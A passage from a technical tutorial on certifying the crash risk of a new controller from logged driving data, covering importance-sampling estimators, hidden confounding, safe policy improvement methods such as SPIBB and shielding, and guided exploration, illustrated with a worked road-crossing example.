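| How the filter treats the logs | Certified risk | Risk with the worst permitted controller | Actions blocked |
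|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities taken as exact (plug-in) | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logging agent alone | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Block pairs with fewer than 10 records | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets, unrestricted where data are short | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The certificate that covered only the logging agent was correct for that agent, which never took a harmful route, but it failed when another controller ran behind the same filter. The Bayesian version was as safe as the confidence sets but blocked twice as many actions, and its bound depends on a prior that the engineer has to choose. With the confidence sets, the certified risk was exactly zero whatever the remaining probabilities were, because the blocked actions were the only ways to reach harm.

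## Estimating the new controller's risk by reweighting logged episodes

All the bounds so far depend on a table of transition probabilities learned from the logs. If the states in that table leave out something important, the certificate has the same flaw. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a policy would perform from episodes that a different policy produced. Its simplest form needs no transition model, so an engineer can use it to check a certificate.

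### Weighting whole episodes

Let π_log be the logging policy and π the new controller. All episodes at the crossing start in the same state, so the probability of an episode τ under the new controller is a product over its steps:

Pr_π(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The probability under the logging policy is the same product with π_log in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels every factor P:

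w(τ) = Pr_π(τ) / Pr_log(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_log(aₜ | sₜ)

Let Y(τ) be 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Then

Σ_τ Pr_log(τ) w(τ) Y(τ) = Σ_τ Pr_π(τ) Y(τ),

and the right-hand side is the new controller's risk. The average of w·Y over the logged episodes is therefore correct on average, without any estimate of P. This method is called *importance sampling*. The cancellation works only if P is the same under both policies, so the method can't detect a dynamics shift. The logging policy must also sometimes take every action that the new controller takes.

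Both policies always brake in "near", so the weights at the crossing are the step 1 ratios from the coverage check, 50 for each "go" episode and 0 for each "wait" episode. Each crash after "go" therefore adds 50/10,000, or 0.5%, to the risk estimate. Like the plug-in model's, the estimate is zero in about 82% of datasets, and it is at least 0.5% in the rest. The effective sample size, again about 200, just meets Steier's threshold, but 200 episodes with the new controller would produce only 0.2 crashes on average. For rare events, the engineer should check that the effective sample size multiplied by the risk in question is well above 1.

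A human driver's action probabilities are unknown, so the engineer also has to estimate π_log. If the estimate for "go" were 1% instead of 2%, every weight would double, and so would the estimated risk. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This cancels the error at the crossing but adds a small bias in small samples.

### Why long episodes are a problem

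An episode's weight is the product, over all its decisions, of the new controller's probability of the logged action divided by the driver's, so weights vary widely when episodes contain many decisions. Suppose a vehicle makes ten decisions a second for 20 seconds, and at each one the driver brakes with probability 0.5 and the new controller with probability 0.6. The average squared ratio per decision is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. Over 200 decisions, the average squared weight is 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, so 10,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size of about four.

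Jiang and Xie give an error bound proportional to √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio at a single decision, H is the number of decisions and n is the number of episodes. Cᴴ stays small only if C exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H. To keep it small over 200 decisions, the new controller's probability of taking any action could be at most about 1.005 times the driver's.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, computed the variance of the weights exactly for a small simulated problem. It was 2.8 with 4 decisions, 256 with 16, and 5.8 billion with 64. When Rawat estimated the same variances from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, because the episodes responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample. An effective sample size computed from the logged weights can therefore be misleadingly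 large because the largest weights are missing.

The problem can be severe in real logs. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies for stroke patients. The effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

Some researchers make the new policy more like the old one before evaluating it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) mixes each recommended action with a small share of the clinicians' estimated behaviour, so fewer patients have zero weight. The estimate then describes the mixture, not the policy to be deployed.

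### Estimators with smaller weights

*Per-step* importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made before it, because later decisions can't affect it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode, but not with crash counts if the episode ends at the crash, since there are no later decisions to leave out.

*Marginalised* importance sampling replaces the product with the ratio between the two policies' occupancies at each step, which pools all histories that lead to the same state. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the weight is 2 at every step instead of about a million for a 20-step episode. In Rawat's example with 64 decisions, the variance of the occupancy ratio was 6.28, compared with 5.8 billion for the product.

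However, the engineer has to estimate the occupancies from logged transitions, which requires a state that captures everything relevant about the past. Learning the ratios with neural networks can also fail. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested one such method, GenDICE, on two simulators of sepsis patients. In 18 of 50 trials on one simulator and 14 of 50 on the other, its estimate differed from the true value by more than 1.

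*Doubly robust* estimators combine the weights with a fitted prediction. For a single decision, let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted crash probability after action a, and Q̂(s, π) its average over the new controller's actions. The estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Q̂(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The second term corrects the prediction using its weighted errors on the logs. The result is right on average if either the prediction or the action probabilities are right. Suppose the crash probability predicted from track tests is 0.2% for "go". If the logs contain 200 "go" episodes and no crash, the correction is 50 × 200/10,000 × (0 − 0.2%) = −0.2%, and the estimate is zero again. With one crash, the estimate is 0.5%. The prediction removes the variation due to which actions the driver happened to take, but not the variation in whether a given "go" ended in a crash. At the crossing, the variation in crashes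 alone gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the true risk.

Rawat compared these methods on a simulated programme that decides each period whether to visit a family at home. The logging policy chose a visit with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The new policy chose one with probability 0.9 for the neediest families and 0.1 for the others. Rawat calculated the true value exactly and ran each test on 500 simulated datasets.

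| Method | Root-mean-square error, 2,000 runs of 16 decisions | Error relative to the true value, 500 runs of 64 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode importance sampling | 1.56 | 285% |
| Per-step importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 0.21 | 13% |
| Plug-in model | 0.11 | 3% |

The plug-in model did best because its states were Markov and its table could represent the true system. When Rawat deliberately misspecified the model, its error doubled. Wrong action probabilities increased error far more. With them, per-step importance sampling overestimated the total reward by 79 on average, although the reward over 16 periods can't exceed 16. The doubly robust estimate stayed nearly unbiased, but its error was 6.4, about eight times its error with the correct probabilities.

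### Confidence bounds on a reweighted estimate

For common outcomes, an engineer can use an interval of the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In Rawat's test with 1,000 runs of 8 decisions, these intervals contained the true value in 94% to 95% of datasets for three of the estimators. They fail for rare crashes, as the textbook interval did, because their width is zero when the logs contain no crash after "go".

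An *empirical Bernstein* bound avoids this by adding a term for the largest value that an outcome could have taken. If the weighted outcomes lie between 0 and c, have mean m and sample variance σ̂², the true mean is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

m + √( 2σ̂² ln(2/α) / n ) + 7c ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

Subtracting the same two terms from m gives a lower bound. At the crossing, c is 50, and with α = 0.05 the upper bound is 4.3% if the logs contain no crash after "go" and 6.2% if they contain one. The lower bound is zero in both cases. With no crash, the exact interval for crashes per "go" episode gave a tighter upper bound of 1.5%, because it uses the fact that all the non-zero weights are equal.

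Engineers often cap large weights to reduce the variance. A lower bound on a reward stays valid under a cap, because capping can only reduce the average. For a crash count, the same reduction can understate the risk. With a cap of 10 at the crossing, a crash would add 0.1% to the estimated risk instead of 0.5%. An engineer who wants to cap should instead bound the probability of a safe ending from below. This method can give a loose bound even without a cap. At the crossing, it gives an upper bound on the risk of about 23% from 200 safe "go" episodes.

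High-confidence policy improvement also uses lower bounds of this kind, replacing the old policy only when a bound shows that the new one is better.

### Do the estimates predict performance after deployment?

Rawat's benchmark compares the estimates with a computed truth rather than a deployed system. Evidence from deployment is scarcer, and most of it concerns fitted value functions or learned models rather than weights. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluated four policy changes that a company had already tested by splitting real users between the old and new policies. Both of its offline scores, one from a learned model and one from a fitted value function, got the direction of all four changes right. Random guessing would do that one time in 16. The paper doesn't claim that the scores give unbiased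 estimates of the size of the effect.

Results for ranking in robotics are similar. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports on 15 models whose success rates in real trials ranged from 17% to 91%. The rank correlation with these success rates was 0.94 for SoftOPC, an offline score, and only 0.48 for the training error of the value functions.

Ranking policies is easier than estimating their performance, because estimates from the same logs tend to be wrong in the same direction, and these shared errors partly cancel when policies are compared. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) reports that offline evaluation can therefore pick the wrong algorithm less often than a live experiment, even though each of its estimates is less accurate. A certificate depends on the actual level of risk, so the shared errors don't cancel.

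A driving policy's similarity to the recorded driver is a poor substitute for any of these estimates. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compared three policies on 1,500 recorded segments held out from training. The policy trained only on recordings had the smallest trajectory error, 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for two policies trained in simulators, but it failed the tests in which its own steering affected what happened next. The other two went into use in openpilot, a driver-assistance system.

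### When the driver acts on something the log leaves out

Importance sampling gives the right answer only if the log contains everything that influenced both the driver's choice and what happened next. Statisticians call this assumption *sequential ignorability* and call a violation of it *hidden confounding*.

Suppose that in "near" the driver glances at the other motorist, then either brakes or rolls on. In 20% of encounters the other motorist hasn't noticed the vehicle. The log doesn't record whether the other motorist has noticed.

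| Other motorist | Share of encounters | Driver brakes in | Crash probability if braking | Crash probability if rolling on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasn't noticed | 20% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Has noticed | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | 1% |

Braking is safer in both situations, but it looks worse in the log because half of the recorded brakings come from the dangerous encounters, compared with 6% of the recorded cases of rolling on. In the log, 5.3% of brakings end in a crash, compared with 2.7% of the cases of rolling on. The true crash rates are 2.4% for a controller that always brakes and 6.8% for one that never does. An optimiser using the logged rates would choose to roll on, which would nearly double the driver's own crash rate of 3.5%.

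Reweighting doesn't correct for the glance missing from the log. The driver brakes in 32% of encounters overall, so each episode with braking gets weight 1/0.32, and the estimated risk of always braking is 5.3%. If the log recorded the glance, the weights would be 1/0.8 or 1/0.2, depending on the glance, and the estimate would be 2.4%.

### Sensitivity bounds

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that no method can determine a policy's value if hidden confounding can be arbitrarily strong. It therefore assumes a limit Γ on how much the hidden cue can change the odds of an action, where Γ = 1 means the cue has no influence. In the example, the odds of braking are 4 to 1 if the other motorist hasn't noticed and 1 to 4 otherwise, so Γ must be at least 16.

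For a single decision, the bound is easy to compute. The risk of always braking is 0.32 × 5.3% + 0.68 × x, where x is the crash rate if the driver had braked in the encounters where they rolled on. The limit implies that the odds corresponding to x are within a factor of Γ of the odds of a crash in the recorded brakings.

| Assumed limit Γ | Risk of always braking | Risk of always rolling on |
|---|---|---|
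| 1 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 3.5% to 8.5% | 2.3% to 3.5% |
| 16 | 1.9% to 34% | 1.9% to 12% |
| Truth | 2.4% | 6.8% |

At Γ = 2 the ranges begin to overlap, so a cue that doubles the odds of braking would be enough to undermine the log's evidence in favor of rolling on. At Γ = 16 the ranges contain the true values but are too wide to help choose between the two controllers. The engineer can't determine the right value of Γ from the log and has to judge it from outside information, such as drivers' accounts of what they look at or cabin camera footage.

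The ranges widen quickly over several decisions. Rawat reports that comparisons of treatment policies held up with Γ above 5 when only one decision was open to confounding, but that the bounds were already losing their usefulness near 1.5 when every decision was. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) obtains bounds with confounding at every step by assuming that the hidden variable is drawn afresh each time. This assumption is doubtful in traffic, where a motorist who is looking at a phone will often still be looking at it a second later. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) treats episodes of unlimited length by searching over all occupancy ratios that fit both the logs and the assumed limit on confounding.

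### Comparing the estimate with the certificate

A typical log from the crossing gives a reweighted estimate of zero and a model-based certificate of 2.5%. The two are compatible because the certificate is only an upper bound on the risk. They conflict if the lower confidence limit of the reweighted estimate is above the certificate. If the certificate holds with 95% confidence and the lower limit with 97.5%, chance alone produces a conflict in at most 7.5% of datasets.

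When the certificate and the reweighted estimate conflict, the states often leave out something about the past. Weighting whole episodes doesn't require the Markov property, and Jiang and Xie note that it also works for partially observed systems. Suppose a waiting vehicle also ends up in "near" 1% of the time, and braking there fails only 0.5% of the time, compared with 20% after "go". In 100,000 logged episodes, the "brake" row then combines about 980 encounters after waiting with 200 after "go", for a total of 45 crashes. Robust value iteration certifies a risk of at most about 0.6% for the new controller. But 40 of the 2,000 "go" episodes crashed, so the reweighted estimate is 2%, with a lower limit of 1.4%. The certificate is wrong, and the engineer should split "near" according to how the vehicle got there.

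A next state missing from the engineer's list, wrong action probabilities or a programming error can also cause a conflict. Marginalised weights are less useful for this check because they depend on the same states as the certificate.

The stroke study used a related test, comparing a doubly robust estimate with one from a fitted value function. The two estimates differed by 0.055, more than the study's tolerance of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007.

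Agreement between the learned model and the reweighted estimate is weaker evidence, because both methods use the same logs and assume that the system won't change and that the logs leave out nothing relevant. For example, in the case of the driver who glances at the other motorist, both methods give a crash rate of 5.3% for braking.

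## Choosing a controller that is provably no worse than the logged one

At the crossing, the tightest certificate for the new controller was 1.5%, more than seven times the human driver's risk. An engineer with a working system may accept a weaker promise, namely that the replacement is no worse than what it replaces. Researchers call the search for such a replacement *safe policy improvement*. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in the true system. A method solves the problem if the policy π_new that it returns satisfies

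Pr( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_log) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π_log is the logging policy, which this literature usually calls the "baseline". The probability refers to the draw of the logs, and ζ is the loss that the engineer will tolerate. With a reward of 1 for each safe episode, ζ is the largest tolerated increase in the crash probability. At the crossing, ζ = 0.001 would allow the risk to rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

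Returning the logging policy itself always satisfies the definition. The methods differ in how much evidence they need before they change anything.

### Testing a candidate on held-out episodes

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a direct test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The engineer splits the logs in two and computes a candidate controller from one part. The engineer then reweights the episodes in the other part by importance sampling to get a lower confidence bound on the candidate's reward. The candidate replaces the logging policy only if this bound is above the logging policy's performance.

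The test also works with infinitely many states, but it relies on importance sampling, which has trouble with long episodes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a proof that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The choice of confidence bound also matters. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) points out that the 2015 tests treat the reweighted estimate as normally distributed, which is false when there are few episodes. Suppose the engineer at the crossing holds out 5,000 episodes, of which 100 contain "go", and braking actually fails 5% of the time. Always going then has a risk of 0.5%, compared with 0.206% for the driver. In 61% of held-out sets, none of the 100 "go" episodes ends in a crash, so a normal interval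 for the crash count has zero width and the test accepts a controller that is 2.4 times as risky as the driver.

An exact test would reject the controller, because the exact upper limit on its risk after 100 safe "go" episodes is 3.0%. The test would also reject the original, safer controller, where braking fails 1% of the time. To accept the safer controller about four times in five, the test needs around 10,000 held-out "go" episodes, or 500,000 logged episodes from the same driver.

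### Comparing both controllers in the same model

Instead of bounding each controller separately, the engineer can bound the difference between them. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed this in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016). Their objective is

max_π min_m [ J(π, m) − J(π_log, m) ],

where m ranges over the models consistent with the data. Both controllers face the same model, so any uncertainty that affects them equally cancels.

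Comparing the two controllers in the same model can give a much tighter bound. For example, if the logs contain 20 crashes in 9,800 waits, the crash probability of "wait" is between 0.12% and 0.32%. If the engineer compares the worst case for a controller that always waits with the best case for the driver, the new controller might be 0.19 percentage points worse. But the driver also waits 98% of the time, so in any single model the two risks differ by only 2% of the gap between the risks of "wait" and "go". Always waiting is therefore at most 0.006 percentage points worse.

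This optimisation is NP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. For a single controller, robust value iteration can choose the worst probabilities one row at a time. This doesn't work for the difference between two controllers, because probabilities that make the new controller perform worse may also make the logging policy perform worse, and the worst probabilities for the difference depend on how often each controller reaches the row.

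Petrik and colleagues also proposed two approximations. The first assumes that the model has no error for the states and actions the logging policy visits. Laroche and colleagues object that when the logging policy tries every action in every state, this amounts to trusting the plug-in model completely. The second subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√N(s, a) from each reward. It has no proof of safety and is sensitive to the size of the penalty. In a small grid experiment by Laroche and colleagues, a penalty constant of 0.003 worked very well on average, 0.002 behaved like the plug-in method, and 0.004 made the agent so cautious that it ignored its goal.

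### Copying the logging policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation by limiting where the new controller may differ from the old one. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), takes as input the logs, the logging policy and a visit threshold N_min. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline.

1. Count the visits to every state-action pair and build the plug-in model.
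2. Mark every pair with fewer than N_min visits.
3. Start from the logging policy and compute the value of each action in the plug-in model.
4. In each state, give every marked action exactly the probability it has under the logging policy. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
5. Recompute the values for this new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

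Suppose the logging policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the logs contain too few uses of the third. The new controller keeps the third action's probability at 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.8 to the better of the other two.

At the crossing, a threshold of 100 visits marks "brake" (20 visits) and "swerve" (none). In "near", the new controller therefore copies the driver and always brakes. In "approach", neither "wait" nor "go" is marked, so the algorithm picks the one with the lower plug-in risk, which is "go" whenever the logs contain no crash after braking.

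The new controller can rely on "brake" with only 20 records because it brakes exactly as the driver did. Each of the 200 "go" episodes already shows what happens after going and then acting as the driver would, so the relevant count is 200. However, 200 safe episodes only show that the risk is below 1.5%, so at this threshold the engineer can promise a loss of at most 1.3 percentage points, which is more than six times the driver's entire risk.

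If braking fails 5% of the time, the rule makes the same mistake as the plug-in method. In the 36% of datasets without a crash after braking, it picks a controller about 2.4 times as risky as the driver. A threshold of 500 would prevent this by marking "go", but the algorithm would then return the driver's policy unchanged. With ten times as many logs and a threshold of 2,000, the rule would choose wrongly in about 2% of datasets.

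### How many visits the theorem requires

The theorem for SPIBB states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N_min) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ) ) − G,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and G is the improvement that the plug-in model predicts. A larger predicted improvement leaves a smaller possible loss.

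Solving for N_min with G = 0 gives the threshold:

N_min = 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ).

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of V_max, the first factor is 32 × 100 × 400 = 1,280,000 and the logarithm is 25.6. The threshold is therefore about 33 million visits for each state-action pair that the algorithm may change. Under the same conditions, an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues requires 8.2 million visits to every pair. SPIBB's advantage is that its guarantee still holds when some pairs fall below the threshold.

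A tenth of V_max is also a large loss to allow. If the reward is the probability of finishing safely, the crash risk could rise by 10 percentage points. Reducing ζ to 0.1 percentage points multiplies the threshold by 10,000, to about 330 billion visits.

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 20 for most of their results. Even with 20 visits per pair, the first term of the formula is 128 times V_max, which is more than any policy can lose. The guarantee is therefore uninformative at these thresholds, and their experiments test only the algorithm.

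The main experiment used a 5 by 5 grid with 4 actions, where the logging policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers drew 100,000 datasets and measured the average result in the worst 1% of runs. The plug-in method improved on the logging policy on average, but it sometimes produced terrible policies even from large datasets, because some state-action pairs still appeared only once or twice. SPIBB did at least as well as the logging policy in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight losses with low thresholds and only ten logged episodes. A robust method that maximised the worst-case reward did worse than the plug-in method. Its agents stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

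The researchers then generated random systems with 50 states. With a nearly optimal logging policy, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor logging policy, the plug-in method was better on average because almost any change was an improvement.

These results don't carry over to rare crashes. Ordinary moves in the grid go wrong a quarter of the time, so 20 visits are enough to learn a good deal about an action, but 20 brakings at the crossing usually include no crash.

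Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. This variant has no guarantee, but it was usually safer and better than the version with one, probably because a competent logging policy avoids bad actions, so rarely logged actions tend to be bad. When the researchers collected the data with a random policy, the variant lost its advantage.

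### Small changes instead of all or nothing

With a visit threshold, an action with 99 records is frozen and one with 100 is free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_log(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks as 1/√N(s, a). The optimiser can make a large change to a well-recorded action or a small change to a poorly recorded one. One version of the algorithm solves a linear programme in each state. A faster one repeatedly moves probability from the worst action to the action that offers the largest gain per unit of error.

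At the crossing, with four pairs and δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.23 for "go" and 0.03 for "wait". A budget of ε = 0.01 then lets the share of "go" rise from 2% to about 5.9%. If braking fails 5% of the time and the logs happen not to show it, the risk becomes only 1.06 times as high, instead of 2.4 times. If braking is as safe as in the original example, the risk falls only slightly, from 0.198% to 0.194%.

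Nadjahi and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget loses at most εV_max / (1 − γ) if, in every state, its actions are on average at least as good as the logging policy's, measured by the logging policy's values in the plug-in model. For policies improved over several rounds, they also assume that the errors at the pairs that follow an action are not much larger than the error at the action itself. The crossing fits this assumption badly, because "go" has 200 records and the "brake" that follows it has 20. The bound under this assumption grows with the cube of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), faster than the SPIBB bound.

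### When nobody knows the logging policy

SPIBB has to copy the logging policy, but a human driver's action probabilities are unknown. Simão and colleagues estimate them by counting, as N(s, a)/N(s), and use a uniform distribution in states that the logs don't contain. They prove that any guarantee for a known logging policy then still holds with an extra loss of

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2K) ),

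where R_max is the largest reward in one step, K is the number of logged episodes and δ′ is an extra error probability that counts twice. For the 25-state grid with δ′ = 0.05, keeping this extra loss below 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes. In practice the researchers found little difference between a known and an estimated logging policy.

The uniform default can be unsafe in situations missing from the data. With only 100 logged episodes at the crossing, "near" is absent from 82% of datasets. The estimated driver would then swerve in half of all close encounters, although the real driver never swerved in one. An engineer can avoid this by choosing a safe default by hand.

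### Reducing the amount of data

The factor 2^S in the SPIBB theorem comes from bounding the error of a whole row at once. *More for Less* (Wienhöft and colleagues, 2023) removes it by rewriting the system so that every state-action pair has at most two possible next states, then using an exact interval for each two-way transition. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) restates this bound and describes it as the best known. The table applies it to the 25-state grid and to a system with 118,000 states, the size of a simplified Pac-Man game that later work uses as a test. Both have 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of V_max.

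| Bound | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 118,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB theorem | 33 million | 105 billion |
| Wienhöft and colleagues | 13 million | 34 million |

Large systems need far less data with this improvement, but still far more than most logs contain. Most of the remaining requirement comes from the tolerated loss and the horizon, which better intervals can't change.

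Engelen and colleagues instead make each record count more than once. The same unknown probability often applies in many places. In a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be equal in every cell. An engineer who knows which rows share their probabilities can pool the records from those rows into one count. The researchers tested this on several standard problems and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, with 1,024 repetitions each and a threshold of 200. On the grid and on rock-paper-scissors, their method needed less than a hundredth of the data that SPIBB needed for similar performance.

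Pooling can also make losses larger, because one wrong estimate affects many rows. In three of the five problems, some runs performed worse than the logging policy, and the drops were larger with pooling. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced these drops in rock-paper-scissors. The losses stayed within the guarantee, but the guarantee was very loose and allowed a loss of about 2,895 in a taxi problem. At the crossing, the engineer could add brakings from other junctions to the 20 in "near". The count would grow quickly, but the result would depend on braking failing equally often at all the junctions.

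Another of their techniques needs no data. It removes an action if its best possible outcome is worse than what another action achieves even with the worst luck. On two of the problems, this also cut the data requirement by about a factor of 100. It removes nothing at the crossing, because every action there might lead either to a crash or to safety.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) addresses systems too large for visit counts. The method learns a model that predicts rewards and next states from compressed observations, and bounds the loss by the model's average prediction error on data from the current policy. The bound holds only if the new policy stays close to the current one. For every action, the new probability divided by the old one must be below 1/γ, which is about 1.053 for γ = 0.95. At the crossing, one update could raise the probability of "go" from 2% to 2.1%.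 Reaching 50% would take at least 63 updates, each followed by collecting new data from the updated controller.

This method is meant for gradual changes in a running system, not for a fixed batch of logs. In tests on 57 Atari games, it did at least as well as PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. A variant that improved the policy only on runs simulated by the learned model scored below the comparison methods. Average error is also a weak measure of crash risk, because a rare crash adds very little to it.

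A controller can also abstain from making a decision. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies single decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm uses half of the data to find the best policy and all policies that are nearly as good. For each nearly-as-good policy, it creates a new policy that abstains wherever that policy and the best one differ. It then uses the second half of the data to choose among these new policies. At the crossing, abstaining would mean handing the decision back to the human driver.

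If the controller can abstain and leave the choice to a human, its gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n records, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of the usual 1/√n. But the bound assumes each abstention earns the average result of the two options plus a small bonus, which may differ from what the human would achieve. The bound also grows as 1/κ², where κ is the smallest probability with which the logging policy chose either option. It is 625 times larger for a driver who goes 2% of the time than for one who goes half the time.

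### Shielding the fallback

All these methods assume that the logging policy is safe to fall back on. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) drop this assumption and add a *shield*, a rule that blocks dangerous actions. The engineer has to know which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The method has four steps.

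1. Build an interval MDP from the logs, using Hoeffding's inequality and a total error probability of δ.
2. For each pair, compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards.
3. Block every action for which this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is a risk limit. Remove the blocked actions from the logging policy and divide their probability equally among the permitted ones.
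4. Run SPIBB with this shielded logging policy as the fallback, and treat blocked pairs as marked.

At the crossing, with δ = 0.1 and no recorded crash after braking, the worst-case risk is about 1.8% for "wait", 7.6% for "go" and 36% for "brake". With θ = 0.05, the shield blocks "go", including in the 36% of datasets where plain SPIBB would have made the dangerous choice. With θ = 0.2, which the researchers used on three of their four test problems, it permits "go". In "near", no action meets either limit. The theorem assumes that every state has a permitted action, so it doesn't apply here. In such states the method allows the actions closest to the limit, in this case braking.

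Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each problem, with visit thresholds of 3 or 7. Shielding generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs with small datasets, while shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally with large datasets. The difference was greatest in the simplified Pac-Man game, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The researchers measured safety only indirectly, through negative rewards. The shielded logging policy sometimes got worse with more data, because narrower intervals let more risky actions pass a fixed limit.

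The guarantee is that after any permitted action, some way of continuing keeps the risk within θ. It doesn't limit the total risk of a controller that keeps taking permitted risks. Suppose that each of ten steps offers a harmless action and a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits the shortcut every time, since the vehicle could always behave safely afterwards. A controller that takes all ten shortcuts crashes 65% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk, which keeps the computation manageable. The filter by Baheri and Wei does limit the total risk, because its certificate covers the worst sequence of permitted actions.

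### When the logged controller is itself unsafe

A guarantee that a controller is "no worse than the logging policy" is relative. If the logged human driver crashed in 5% of episodes, a replacement that also crashed in 5% would satisfy it. Galesloot and colleagues criticize SPIBB for this reason, since it does not limit the actual risk of the policies it returns.

The engineer can often supply the missing limit, because the logs record how the logging policy performed. With 20 crashes in 10,000 episodes, the logging policy's crash risk is at most 0.31% with 97.5% confidence. If ζ refers to crash probability, the new controller's risk is then at most 0.31% plus ζ, with a total error probability of δ plus 2.5%. If that risk limit is too high, no method that only compares the two controllers can show that the new one is acceptable.

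When the reward combines safety with other objectives, a controller can score higher than the logged one and still be less safe. Suppose an episode at the crossing earns 1 point for going and loses 100 points for a crash, and braking fails 5% of the time. The driver averages about −0.19 points. The controller that always goes averages 0.5, so it counts as an improvement even with ζ = 0, although it crashes 2.4 times as often. The engineer should therefore compare crash probabilities separately from the other objectives. Satija and colleagues extended SPIBB in 2021 with separate constraints on expected costs.

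## Collecting the missing data by guided exploration

An engineer who is allowed to choose the actions does not have to wait for the logging policy to produce the missing records. At the crossing, the certificate for the controller that always goes falls just below the human driver's 0.2% after about 1,000 brakings in "near". The time needed to collect those brakings depends on how often somebody chooses "go".

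| Choice in "approach" | Episodes for 1,000 brakings | Expected crashes if braking fails 1% of the time | Expected crashes if braking fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in 2% of episodes (logging driver) | 500,000 | 990 | 1,030 |
| Goes in 10% | 100,000 | 190 | 230 |
| Always goes | 10,000 | 10 | 50 |

The 1,000 brakings cause 10 or 50 crashes in every row of the table, and all the other crashes come from waiting. Choosing the actions therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the crash risk of each record. Over 10,000 episodes the logging driver would crash about 20 times, so always going would cause either 10 fewer crashes or 30 more, and the engineer doesn't know beforehand which.

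### Sample, infer, solve

The row that needs data is obvious at the crossing, but in a system with thousands of states, an algorithm has to work this out while it samples. Ashok and colleagues published the first such algorithm with a PAC guarantee that was practical for MDPs without a time limit. It computes the highest probability with which any controller can reach a given set of states. If those are the bad states, this probability is the worst-case risk.

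1. *Sample.* Run a number of episodes from the start state and count what follows each state-action pair. In the first round, choose actions at random.
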